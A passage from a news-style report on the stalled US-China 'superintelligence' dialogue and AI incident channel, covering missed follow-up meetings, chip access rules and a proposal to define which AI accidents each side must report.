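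The dialogue itself has made less visible progress. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting would come by November. In December, the South China Morning Post found the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear, and Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Washington had meanwhile tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong suggested that officials use the time in between to agree on a definition of an AI accident and on which incidents each side must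 report.
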